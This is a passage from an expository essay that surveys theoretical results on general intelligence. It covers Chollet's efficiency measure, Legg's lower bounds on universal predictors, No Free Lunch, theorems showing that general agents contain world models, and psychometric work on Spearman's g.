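and its intelligence is the average over the tasks. Chollet defines the last three terms with conditional complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of S that the learner's initial state already supplies. *Experience* adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training, again as a share of S. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of S still missing for someone who has both the initial learner and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

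Suppose S takes 1,000 bits, each learner starts with 200 of them, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. A learner that takes in the other 800 bits the first time it meets them scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4 times its skill. A slower learner may need to receive much of the same information again. If its experience comes to 1,800 bits and it reaches the same skill, it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2 times that skill, or half as much.

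This moves the search for simplicity from the skills to the learner, but a learner doesn't have to be simple to score highly on Chollet's measure. Chollet notes that the measure hardly penalises a large system for containing knowledge irrelevant to the task.

Efficiency can also vary from task to task. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a flat map. Chollet reports that they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when the goal is to find the longest route. A learner therefore has a profile of learning speeds, which can also be simple or complex. An average over tasks hides whether the profile is simple or complex, just as the Legg–Hutter score does.

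### Supplying the training history

Suppose a listener receives a complete record of a learner's training for free, including any random choices made along the way. With the same provisos as before,

K(profile | goals, history) ≤ K(learner) + a constant,

because the listener can rerun the training and then run the tests. For the network that learns to recognise objects, the learner takes fewer than 100 lines of code. In principle, then, a learner with a short description has a profile with a short description at any given moment, once its history is known.

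The history, however, can be enormous. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a trained network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, which are all compact. It calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and raises the question of whether an account of vision must include all of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Chollet mentions a program for the video game Dota 2 that trained on 45,000 years of play. Nobody has a full record of a person's life, and rerunning that life isn't a practical way to predict an exam result.

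A summary of a system's learning history might be enough to describe its performance. In the earlier example with ten domains of 100 goals each, stating a separate threshold for each domain took 67 bits. Suppose each threshold follows from the hours of practice in that domain and a single learning speed. A listener who already knows the hours then needs only the speed, which takes about 7 bits. But if the sender also has to state the hours, with the same precision as the thresholds, the message takes about 74 bits, which is more than stating the thresholds directly.

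Whether to count the history as part of the description's length depends on the question. If the question is what kind of learner the system is, it makes sense to leave the history out, because the same 7 bits would also predict the system's results after a different education. If the question is what the system can do now, most of the information needed to answer it is in the history.

A short description of a system's profile, given its training history, isn't evidence of fast learning, either. Chollet describes a table that stores every past situation with a suitable response and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could master any video game. Anyone with its training record can describe its profile in one sentence, by saying that it succeeds close to its stored examples and fails elsewhere. Telling such a table apart from a fast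 learner requires tests on unfamiliar tasks with little practice, because the table would fail them and a fast learner would often succeed.

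## What computability theory says about broadly capable systems

AIXI has a very short definition, but no computer can carry it out. In his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg proved that a program a computer can run must be long if it can learn a wide enough range of patterns, and he worked out almost exactly how long.

### Learning to predict

Legg studies sequence prediction. A *sequence* is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can print, such as 010101... A *predictor* is a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess for the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that every guess is right from some point on. Nobody needs to know when that point has come, and the predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data.

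Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity. Some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. "Always guess 0" learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, because it makes no mistakes after the first million bits. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition learns any sequence that repeats one block, even a random block of a million bits. Every sequence that a program can print also has a predictor only slightly longer than that program, since the predictor can run the program and read off the next bit.

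No predictor, short or long, can learn every sequence. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence that p guesses wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of what p guesses before it has seen anything, and each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the bits before it. Logicians call this kind of argument a *diagonal construction*.

For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit gets every bit of 101010 wrong, even though the pattern is simple. Adding a rule for alternating bits fixes this, but the same construction then gives a new sequence on which the improved predictor fails. Random guessing doesn't help either, because the construction can pick whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right at most half the time on average.

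The sequence that defeats p is hardly more complex than p. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of p and some fixed instructions for running p, flipping each guess and printing the result. If those instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Its complexity is also at most K(p) + c, and therefore

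K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be at least about a million bits long. Legg concludes that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", where "constructive" means that a computer could carry them out.

He also proves that a single sequence can cause the difficulty. For every n, there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. More data from the sequence doesn't help, because the predictor has to start with information that it can't extract from that data.

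### A predictor of nearly the minimum length

A natural way to build a broad predictor is to run every program of up to n bits, discard those whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, and use one of the rest to predict the next bit. But some programs stop printing, and there is no general method for telling whether a program has stalled for good or is just slow. The predictor may therefore wait forever for a stalled program, or give up too early and lose the right one.

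Legg gets round this by writing one number into the predictor. This number, h, is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing for ever. After seeing k bits, the predictor

1. runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits;
2. keeps those whose first k bits match the sequence;
3. guesses the next bit printed by whichever of these programs comes first in a fixed order.

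Early on, the h programs may include some that will later stall. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs can get that far, so the predictor waits for exactly those. Each program that prints a different sequence drops out at its first disagreement, and once all of these are gone, every guess is right.

There are 2^(n+1) − 1 programs of up to n bits, so h is smaller than 2^(n+1). With Legg's code for h, the whole predictor is at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits long, plus a constant for the fixed instructions.

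| n | Possible programs of up to n bits | Length of the predictor, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 18 bits |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 30 bits |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 52 bits |

Raising n from 20 to 40 multiplies the number of programs by about a million but adds only 22 bits to the predictor.

Such predictors exist, but Legg shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state the question has a limit on n above which nobody can use it to prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For reasonable choices, he puts this limit at around n = 1,000. The argument resembles the proof that no program can compute K. If there were a proof for some n above the limit, a short program could find it by searching through proofs and then print the predictor, but no program that short can print such a predictor.

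### How each side can use the result

People who expect many separate abilities can cite the lower bound. Broad competence can't come from an arbitrarily short program, and widening the range of competence always requires more bits eventually.

People who expect a few core skills to be enough can point to the upper bound. Writing out all 2,097,151 programs for n = 20 would take about 40 million bits, whereas Legg's predictor needs 30 bits plus a constant. The predictor's length grows roughly in line with n, while the number of programs it covers can grow exponentially. The extra bits state one count, which determines when the predictor can stop waiting, and don't describe domains. The same procedure then handles every sequence.

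The exponential figure overstates how good the predictor is. Many of the programs print nothing or duplicate one another, and "always guess 0" would also learn many of the sequences. At n = 20 the constant could be far larger than the 30 bits, so the comparison is informative only when n is large.

Both bounds apply to the mechanism, and the profile can still be short, as it is for the machine that stores a million telephone numbers. Legg's predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, so its profile is one threshold on a difficulty ranking, plus some successes above it. A long program isn't necessarily broad, either. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

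### Time, speed and exceptions

The lower bound matters only for sequences that take an enormous number of steps to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose kth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^k steps to compute. After seeing k bits, it runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. By the 300th bit, the limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps. No real computer could compute much of a sequence that exceeded this limit, so the theorem doesn't require a long program to learn the patterns we are likely to meet.

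The short predictor is unusable in practice, however. After only 100 bits, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 2 × 10^35 years. Salamon and colleagues say that learning algorithms that can match any computable predictor fit into 100 lines of Python, but they too assume infinite computing power.

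Limiting computing time for both predictors and sequences brings back the original problem. Flipping a predicted bit takes almost no computation, so a fast predictor fails on a sequence that is nearly as fast to compute. One could add a second predictor that handles this sequence. But Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the enlarged collection fails on the sequence that does the opposite of what it predicts, and that adding many more predictors slows everything down. Legg thought a more useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and consider how quickly a predictor learns. He expected the mathematics to be much harder.

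His definition of learning ignores speed. A predictor that makes a trillion mistakes and then no more has learned the sequence, even if its correct predictions come too late to be useful. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It covers only predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so the lower bound doesn't apply to a predictor that learns only 99% of them, or only the ones that matter to people.

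### From prediction to action

Most goals require a system to act as well as predict. Legg argues informally that his result about prediction also applies to acting, because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict which actions will bring them. But an agent doesn't always need to predict, since an environment can be very complex and still reward every action equally.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes, for any agent that a computer can run, an environment in which that agent never gets any reward. The agent has two actions, "up" and "down". The environment uses a copy of the agent's program to calculate the agent's next choice, then gives a reward of 0 for that choice and 1 for the other. A second agent that always did the opposite of the first would get the maximum reward.

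A bound like Legg's follows from Lattimore and Hutter's proof, although they weren't measuring program lengths. The program for the environment in their proof consists of the agent's program plus some fixed instructions. So if an agent eventually does as well as possible, at least on average, in every environment of up to n bits, its program must be at least about n bits long.

Agents also face a difficulty that predictors don't, because they see only the results of the actions they take. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. An agent that does well there must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment looks the same to this agent, but a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never discovers this because it never tries such a run. Lattimore and Hutter use this example to prove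 that, under the usual ways of discounting future rewards, no agent whose actions follow from its history by a fixed rule ends up acting optimally in every computable environment.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that does achieve this if it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq isn't computable, and no computable agent could do the same. But Inq would be computable for a finite list of environments, such as all those of up to n bits, so an agent with broad but bounded competence is possible in principle.

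A guarantee of eventually performing well is even weaker for agents than for predictors, because an agent's mistakes can permanently limit what it can achieve. The same paper describes an agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing from then on. This agent counts as optimal because no better course is still open to it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that the standard only requires an agent to do as well as it can from the position it has reached. A predictor keeps its later chances after a wrong guess, as does a chess player who loses ten thousand games while learning, but a person learning bomb disposal may not survive a mistake.

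### No Free Lunch

Every sequence in Legg's setting comes from a program, so each has a pattern to find. The *No Free Lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, treat all conceivable patterns as equally likely.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, possibly the same one. A learner has seen the rule turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it turns 0 into. Most people would guess 0, assuming that the rule leaves every number alone. But the examples fit equally well with a rule that turns x into the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, and this rule turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible answers. If all rules are equally likely,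 the learner can infer nothing about 0 from the examples.

Wolpert proved that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all yes-or-no problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

Goldfeder and colleagues use these theorems to argue that AI should specialise. They say that an algorithm does well by fitting its target problem, and that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" has no meaning until someone states which tasks are likely to come up. Hassabis complained that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and No Free Lunch rules out only the universal kind.

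The theorems also give no reason to prefer specialists. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, a learner designed for a single field and one designed for every field both score 50% on unseen cases. A learner does better only where its assumptions fit the problem. Every capable learner therefore needs assumptions, but the theorems don't show whether one set could work for all the domains people care about or whether each domain needs its own.

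### Regularities that domains share

Goldblum and colleagues argue that one set of assumptions can work well on many real problems, because real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Almost every dataset drawn uniformly at random is incompressible, whereas real datasets compress well. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the labels in collections of images and tables, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took far fewer bits than a plain list, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network.

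Compressibility alone doesn't show that different domains have anything in common. Each of twenty domains could follow its own short rule, and a system good at all of them would still need twenty rules. As Salamon and colleagues point out, if one kind of general intelligence is useful for many learning tasks, then a matching "general intelligibility" must be present in all of them.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested this more directly by taking networks designed for photographs and giving them tables, rearranged as images, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, and the researchers proved limits on the error rate that account for most of the networks' success on new cases. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even before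 training, when the models' connections are random.

This is good evidence that a preference for simple patterns helps in domains that look unrelated. But a system could beat random labels in twenty domains and still need a great deal of separate knowledge to become good at any of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this account but ask, "low complexity relative to what?" Nearly any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity if one chooses the programming language to suit it. Appealing to past success doesn't answer the question, because predicting which problems will come next is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

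A toy version of evolution illustrates this. Each creature is born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another. Each day the creatures are tested on a new number, and only those that answer correctly survive. If the first population contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors after three days are right about the three numbers tested, but they do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can favour a useful assumption only if more creatures start with it than would if every rule were equally common. This is probably the case in nature, since simple molecular machinery computes some rules far more readily than others.

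Their own proposal is to favour whatever short programs can compute from the information a learner already has. The ideal version is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, given all that information. They prove that a rival predictor can beat it only to the extent that the rival's program contains further information about the data. Suppose a specialist starts with 500 bits of relevant information that the general predictor lacks. If a predictor's loss on each outcome is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to that outcome, the specialist's total advantage is at most about 500 bits plus a constant, however many predictions they make. Over a million predictions, the average advantage would be tiny.

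If real systems came close to this ideal, specialists' advantage would come from what they know, and a general learner could catch up by acquiring the same information. But Solomonoff induction isn't computable. When computing time is limited, a specialist can also do better by using a faster method, and the theorem sets no limit on that advantage.

### Goals that no general skill reaches

In 2002 Hutter described an algorithm that is close to a universal shortcut. Salamon and colleagues explain that, for any problem in a class, it finds and runs a method that takes at most about five times the shortest running time anyone could prove for that class. The algorithm also needs a fixed extra time for each class, which is impractically long.

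Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem shows that some computable problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on almost all inputs. Salamon and colleagues connect Blum's work with the idea that, for some physical processes, the fastest way to predict the outcome may be to let the process run. This idea is a conjecture about physics and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

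Cryptography provides a more concrete example. A *hash function* turns any string into a scrambled code of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The code takes a fraction of a second to calculate, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the string that is much better than trying candidates one by one. Suppose someone tosses a coin 256 times, writes down the results and publishes only their hash. Anyone with the notes can list the tosses at once, as can a tiny program that contains those 256 bits. Without them, an ordinary computer would need about 6 × 10^76 attempts on average, however well it reasons and plans, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. A resourceful agent might also get hold of the notes, but that skill would not help if they had been burnt.

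If a list contains a thousand such goals, each with its own coin tosses, nothing a system learns from one helps with the next, and each success requires a separate 256 bits. If a system happens to contain a random half of the answers, describing its results takes nearly 1,000 bits. A system that contains none of them fails every time, and "cannot invert hashes" describes all thousand results. Goals that no general skill can achieve therefore add little to the description of a system unless it has acquired some of the answers.

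## World models and planning as a common core

For most goals, unlike reversing a hash, what a system learns in pursuing one often helps with others. Someone who knows how a town's streets connect can walk to the station, the bank or the harbour without learning each route separately. The short description of a capable system might therefore consist of one *world model*, which is information for predicting what follows from each action in each state of an environment, and one planning procedure, which uses the model to choose actions for any goal.

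Suppose an environment has 10 states and 4 actions. For each of the 40 pairs of a state and an action, a world model gives the probability of each of the 10 possible next states. These probabilities add up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and the model has 40 × 9 = 360 free numbers. If each goal is to visit five target states in a given order, there are 100,000 possible goals. With ten targets there are 10 billion, but the model still has 360 free numbers. If we round each number to the nearest fiftieth, the model takes about 2,000 bits, compared with 100,000 for a plain list of passes and failures on the five-target goals. The planning procedure also takes some bits, but the same procedure could work in other environments.

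A system's world model can also explain its failures. Suppose one of the ten states is a back room with a single door, and the system's model wrongly represents the door as always locked. If the system starts outside the room, this one mistake will make it fail every five-target goal that includes the back room, which is 40,951 of the 100,000 goals.

Some researchers think that language models can do tasks they weren't trained on because they have learned a world model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recount in *General agents contain world models*. In principle, an agent with an accurate model can work out good actions for any well-defined goal without practising it. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a system could behave intelligently without an internal model by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues set out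 to prove that a general agent must learn a world model.

### A theorem about general agents

Their theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a fixed sequence of simple ones, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a faulty machine, which takes a series of operations, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option that is more likely to work.

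An agent's policy here gives its next action for each goal and each history of events. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent could, on every goal up to a maximum depth n. (On a very hard goal, it may still fail almost every time.) Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate of P, with an error of at most

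√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, an investigator extracts P by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.5. The agent must press a red or a blue button, then pull the lever 50 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. The button press reveals the agent's choice, so the investigator can stop there and try another value of k.

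When k is 24, the red option works 44% of the time and the blue option 56%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to press blue, because if it pressed red it would succeed about 20% less often than it could. When k is 25, the percentages swap and it has to press red. Because the agent switches at 25 out of 50, the investigator can infer that P is close to 0.5.

Each pull adds two subgoals (pulling the lever and getting the required outcome) and the button adds one, so the depth is 101. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The formula covers every possible case, so it allows more error than this example produces.

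Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has the same error limit of 0.07 if n is 901. For rare events, the error limit can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.001, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 has a limit of about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may act as if the event were impossible.

The proof needs only these either-or tests, not every goal up to depth n. The small environment would need about 18,000 tests, roughly 50 for each of the 360 numbers. An agent that did well on them would have approximately the information it needed for all 10 billion ten-target goals. This is good support for a common core of knowledge, at least within one environment.

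### Immediate goals and the experiments

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If the goal is to have the hatch open at the next step and the agent pulls the lever, we learn that no other action works better, but not whether the lever works 90% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for all such goals sets no limit on any of the probabilities. The same policy would also be perfect in a world where every action had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects were.

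The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent estimated a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. The researchers then tried to recover the true probabilities from the agent's choices alone. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the 10,000-step agents only to 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

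Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the method still worked fairly well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why. It proves that a low average failure rate across the tests is enough to recover a model that is accurate on average, even when the agent makes some choices at random.

The agents in these experiments had world models from the start. The results therefore show that an investigator can recover a model from a policy, but not that agents built without a model develop one.

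### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes much of what people who expect a few core skills want to show. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on every goal up to depth 101. A listener who knows the environment can calculate the best possible success rate for each goal, and the agent's own rate must be within 10% of it. This profile can be described briefly without mentioning a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from uniform competence, but supporting descriptive simplicity would require deriving a regular profile from a model. That derivation can fail, because their own agents had fairly accurate models and still failed some goals completely.

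The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans, because it concludes only that the policy contains the information in a model, whatever mechanism produces the policy. The LessWrong essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* contrasts agents that model their environment with "glorified look-up tables", whose whole policy is in place before they start to act. A table that listed the right first move for each either-or test would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

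These tests also require little planning. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that an agent can act at random after the first move. The goals set no time limit, and the agent will eventually come across the lever and pull it. An agent could therefore pass every test and still be very bad at finding the shortest way to the lever.

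Planning well can take a lot of computation even with a perfect model. With four actions available at each step, there are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. In an environment with ten states, a planner can avoid most of that work by reasoning backwards from the target. Chess has far too many positions for this. Its rules fit on a few pages and specify exactly what each move does to the board, but no computer can work out perfect play from them. Two programs given the same rules can therefore differ greatly in strength, and a program given the rules of twenty games may plan well in some and badly in others. A description of its results would then have to include how well it plans in each game.

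The theorem is also about many goals in one unchanging environment. An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. For example, if each state records both the air pressure and the reading on a barometer, an agent can predict how the two will change together without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know which causes the other to predict what will happen if somebody tampers with the barometer.

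### Hidden states and hidden domains

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see everything, as in most real situations. Cifuentes first extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The condition is needed because an agent that always tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons has a failure rate of at most 0.5, yet we can learn nothing about the lever from its choices. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

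He then proves that the same limit holds in partly observed environments, even one in which every state looks the same, so the agent can't tell where it is. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. To choose the right button, the agent must know how likely the hatch is to open, even if it never sees the hatch or learns whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the agent may not need to know the probabilities if the goals mention only what it observes. When every state looks the same, for instance, the probabilities don't affect its best policy.

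Nayebi studies goals about observations, testing an agent by having it bet on whether a certain observation will follow a series of actions. To do well on average, the agent must remember enough to tell apart any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. These bets don't always reveal exact probabilities, because a 60% chance of rain and a 90% chance call for the same bet. Nayebi shows that an investigator can recover the probabilities by also offering lotteries with known odds and seeing which the agent prefers. His results apply only to distinctions that the tests cover, so an agent may lack information that no goal requires.

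In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that moves among several domains without being told which one it is in. They prove that its memory must distinguish two domains if doing well in both means passing through the same state and taking different actions there. For example, an empty road may look the same in Portugal and Britain, but a driver has to keep right in Portugal and left in Britain, so she must remember which country she is in. She can forget any difference between the countries that never affects what she should do. An agent needs fewer than five bits to remember which of twenty domains it is in, though it also needs to know how to act in each.

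### How long the model has to be

The model for the small environment is short because there are only ten states. Suppose instead that a machine has thirty switches, each on or off, and still four actions. The machine has about a billion states, so a full table of probabilities would have about 4.6 billion billion entries. But if the switches change independently, and the next position of each depends only on the action and the present positions of three switches, 30 × 4 × 8 = 960 numbers are enough. The length of a world model depends on how regular the world is, and the theorem assumes nothing about that regularity.

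People who expect many separate abilities can use this point. If a world contains twenty small environments with nothing in common, and each takes 360 numbers to describe, the model needs 7,200 numbers, and every new environment adds another 360. The system may well use one planner throughout, but almost all of its description will be a list of what it knows about each environment, and that list is just as long if we call it a world model.

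A world model can be useful even if it leaves out a great deal. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) argue that a full world model requires immensely detailed knowledge. They study partial models, which cover only the states and actions that matter for what a user wants done. In tests with tabletop robots, planning with partial models searched fewer options at each step and earned higher rewards than planning with full models. A system with a partial model for each kind of task might still need many of them.

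A system with a long model can still have a short profile, as the telephone machine did. If the listener already knows the world, the sender has to state only the errors in the system's model. For someone like the nurse, the sender has to describe the gaps in her knowledge. That description could be short if the gaps follow a simple rule, such as knowing little about any trade she hasn't practised, but otherwise the sender may have to go through the domains one at a time.

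Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, expect knowledge to be patchy. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% at some goal depth. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than the best agent to get through a certain step, and a goal requires that step 230 times, it succeeds only about a tenth as often as the best agent. The 2025 theorem still holds for any fixed depth, but one can't make the model of such an agent arbitrarily accurate by testing ever deeper goals, because the agent's failure rate won't stay below a fixed limit.

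Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they prove a tighter limit on the error. In one comparison at depth 100, the limit was 0.67 percentage points, against 5.31 for the earlier theorem. Their method needs the true probability to decide whether a transition passes, so it can check an agent only in environments where somebody already knows the transition probabilities.

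They also tried the method in a maze with 625 positions, using an agent that planned with an incomplete model. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent's knowledge had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The planner was the same in both cases. A map of which parts of the maze the agent knew would have been enough to predict the difference, whereas knowing only that it could plan would not.

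## The general factor in people and animals, and generality in one individual

Psychologists have studied for more than a century how well a person's result on one test predicts the same person's results on others. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, published an early study in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared boys' places in four school subjects with their musical talent and with the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. These are the correlations he observed:

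| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they show no straight-line trend. Every correlation in the table is positive. The correlation between French and English is 0.67, so marks in one subject can predict about 45% (0.67 squared) of the variance in the other. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the marks follow bell curves, a boy in the top half of the class for French has about a 73% chance of being in the top half for English.

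Spearman thought that a single general factor, now called *g*, was behind all these correlations. In his model,

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test,

where scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. If French and English have equal loadings, each must be about 0.82. In that case g accounts for 67% of the variance in each subject, although either subject alone predicts only 45% of the variance in the other.

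The model can be tested because it predicts a pattern in the table. Classics should correlate more strongly than French with every other subject, and always by the same ratio. The ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music. These are fairly close to each other for a sample of a few dozen boys. If the model holds, eleven loadings are also enough to reproduce all 55 correlations among eleven tests.

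After correcting for errors of measurement, Spearman put the correlation with g at 0.99 for classics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. These corrections were rough. They also produced correlations above 1, the highest value a true correlation can have, between general intelligence and a general ability to tell sensations apart (1.01 in a village school and 1.04 in the preparatory school).

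### More than one factor

Spearman found an exception in his own data. What two Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. He estimated that about a quarter of what each pair shared was unrelated to the other language. Larger studies later found that many correlations remained after researchers controlled for g. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) says that nobody still seriously defends the strict one-factor model.

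In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities and no g. Scores for these abilities correlated with one another, however, and he later accepted a g above them. John Carroll's three-stratum theory similarly puts g at the top, a few broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists still argue about how the levels connect. In the higher-order model, g affects a vocabulary score only through verbal ability. In the bifactor model, g and verbal ability each affect the score directly. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of comparisons on batteries of mental tests, though some of that advantage may come from its having more adjustable parameters.

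*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) states that g usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Shalizi puts the typical figure closer to a third. The share depends on which tests people take and how the researcher extracts the factor.

Even at the higher figures, g shortens the description of one person's results only modestly. Suppose that g accounts for half the variance in each of ten tests, and a listener wants to know whether a person scored above or below average on each. Without g the message takes 10 bits. The best code that exploits the correlations takes about 8.4. For 1,000 such tests the message falls from 1,000 bits to about 730, whereas a single threshold on a shared difficulty ranking, with fifty exceptions, took 302 bits. The saving is modest because g makes results likely without determining them. Someone whose g is one standard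 deviation above average has an 84% chance of beating the average on any one of these tests, so about 160 of 1,000 results would be exceptions.

### One factor from many causes

In the 1910s Godfrey Thomson showed that a large number of small components could produce a general factor without any single central ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent components, which Thomson called *bonds*, and a test score is the sum of the bonds the test draws on. If two tests each draw on 500 bonds at random, they will have about 250 in common. Half of what determines one score also determines the other, so the expected correlation is 0.5.

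Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, derives the general rule that two tests drawing on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). This equals √p₁ × √p₂, so it has the same form as the product of two loadings. A test that draws on 81% of the bonds should therefore correlate with other tests as if it had a loading of 0.9 on a single factor.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with eleven tests, the number in a widely used IQ battery. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, of which 500 were available to every test and each of the others to only one. By chance, only three abilities were used in all eleven tests. He generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people, and a single factor described 48% of the variance. The scores also passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. Over 1,000 repetitions with new random choices, the factor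 described 29% of the variance on average.

Shalizi points out more generally that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, some weighted sum of the scores will correlate positively with every test and describe more of the variance than any other weighted sum. Extracting such a factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations. He generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and one factor described 47% of the variance on average. He also suspects that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it agrees with the old ones, which would help keep the correlations positive.

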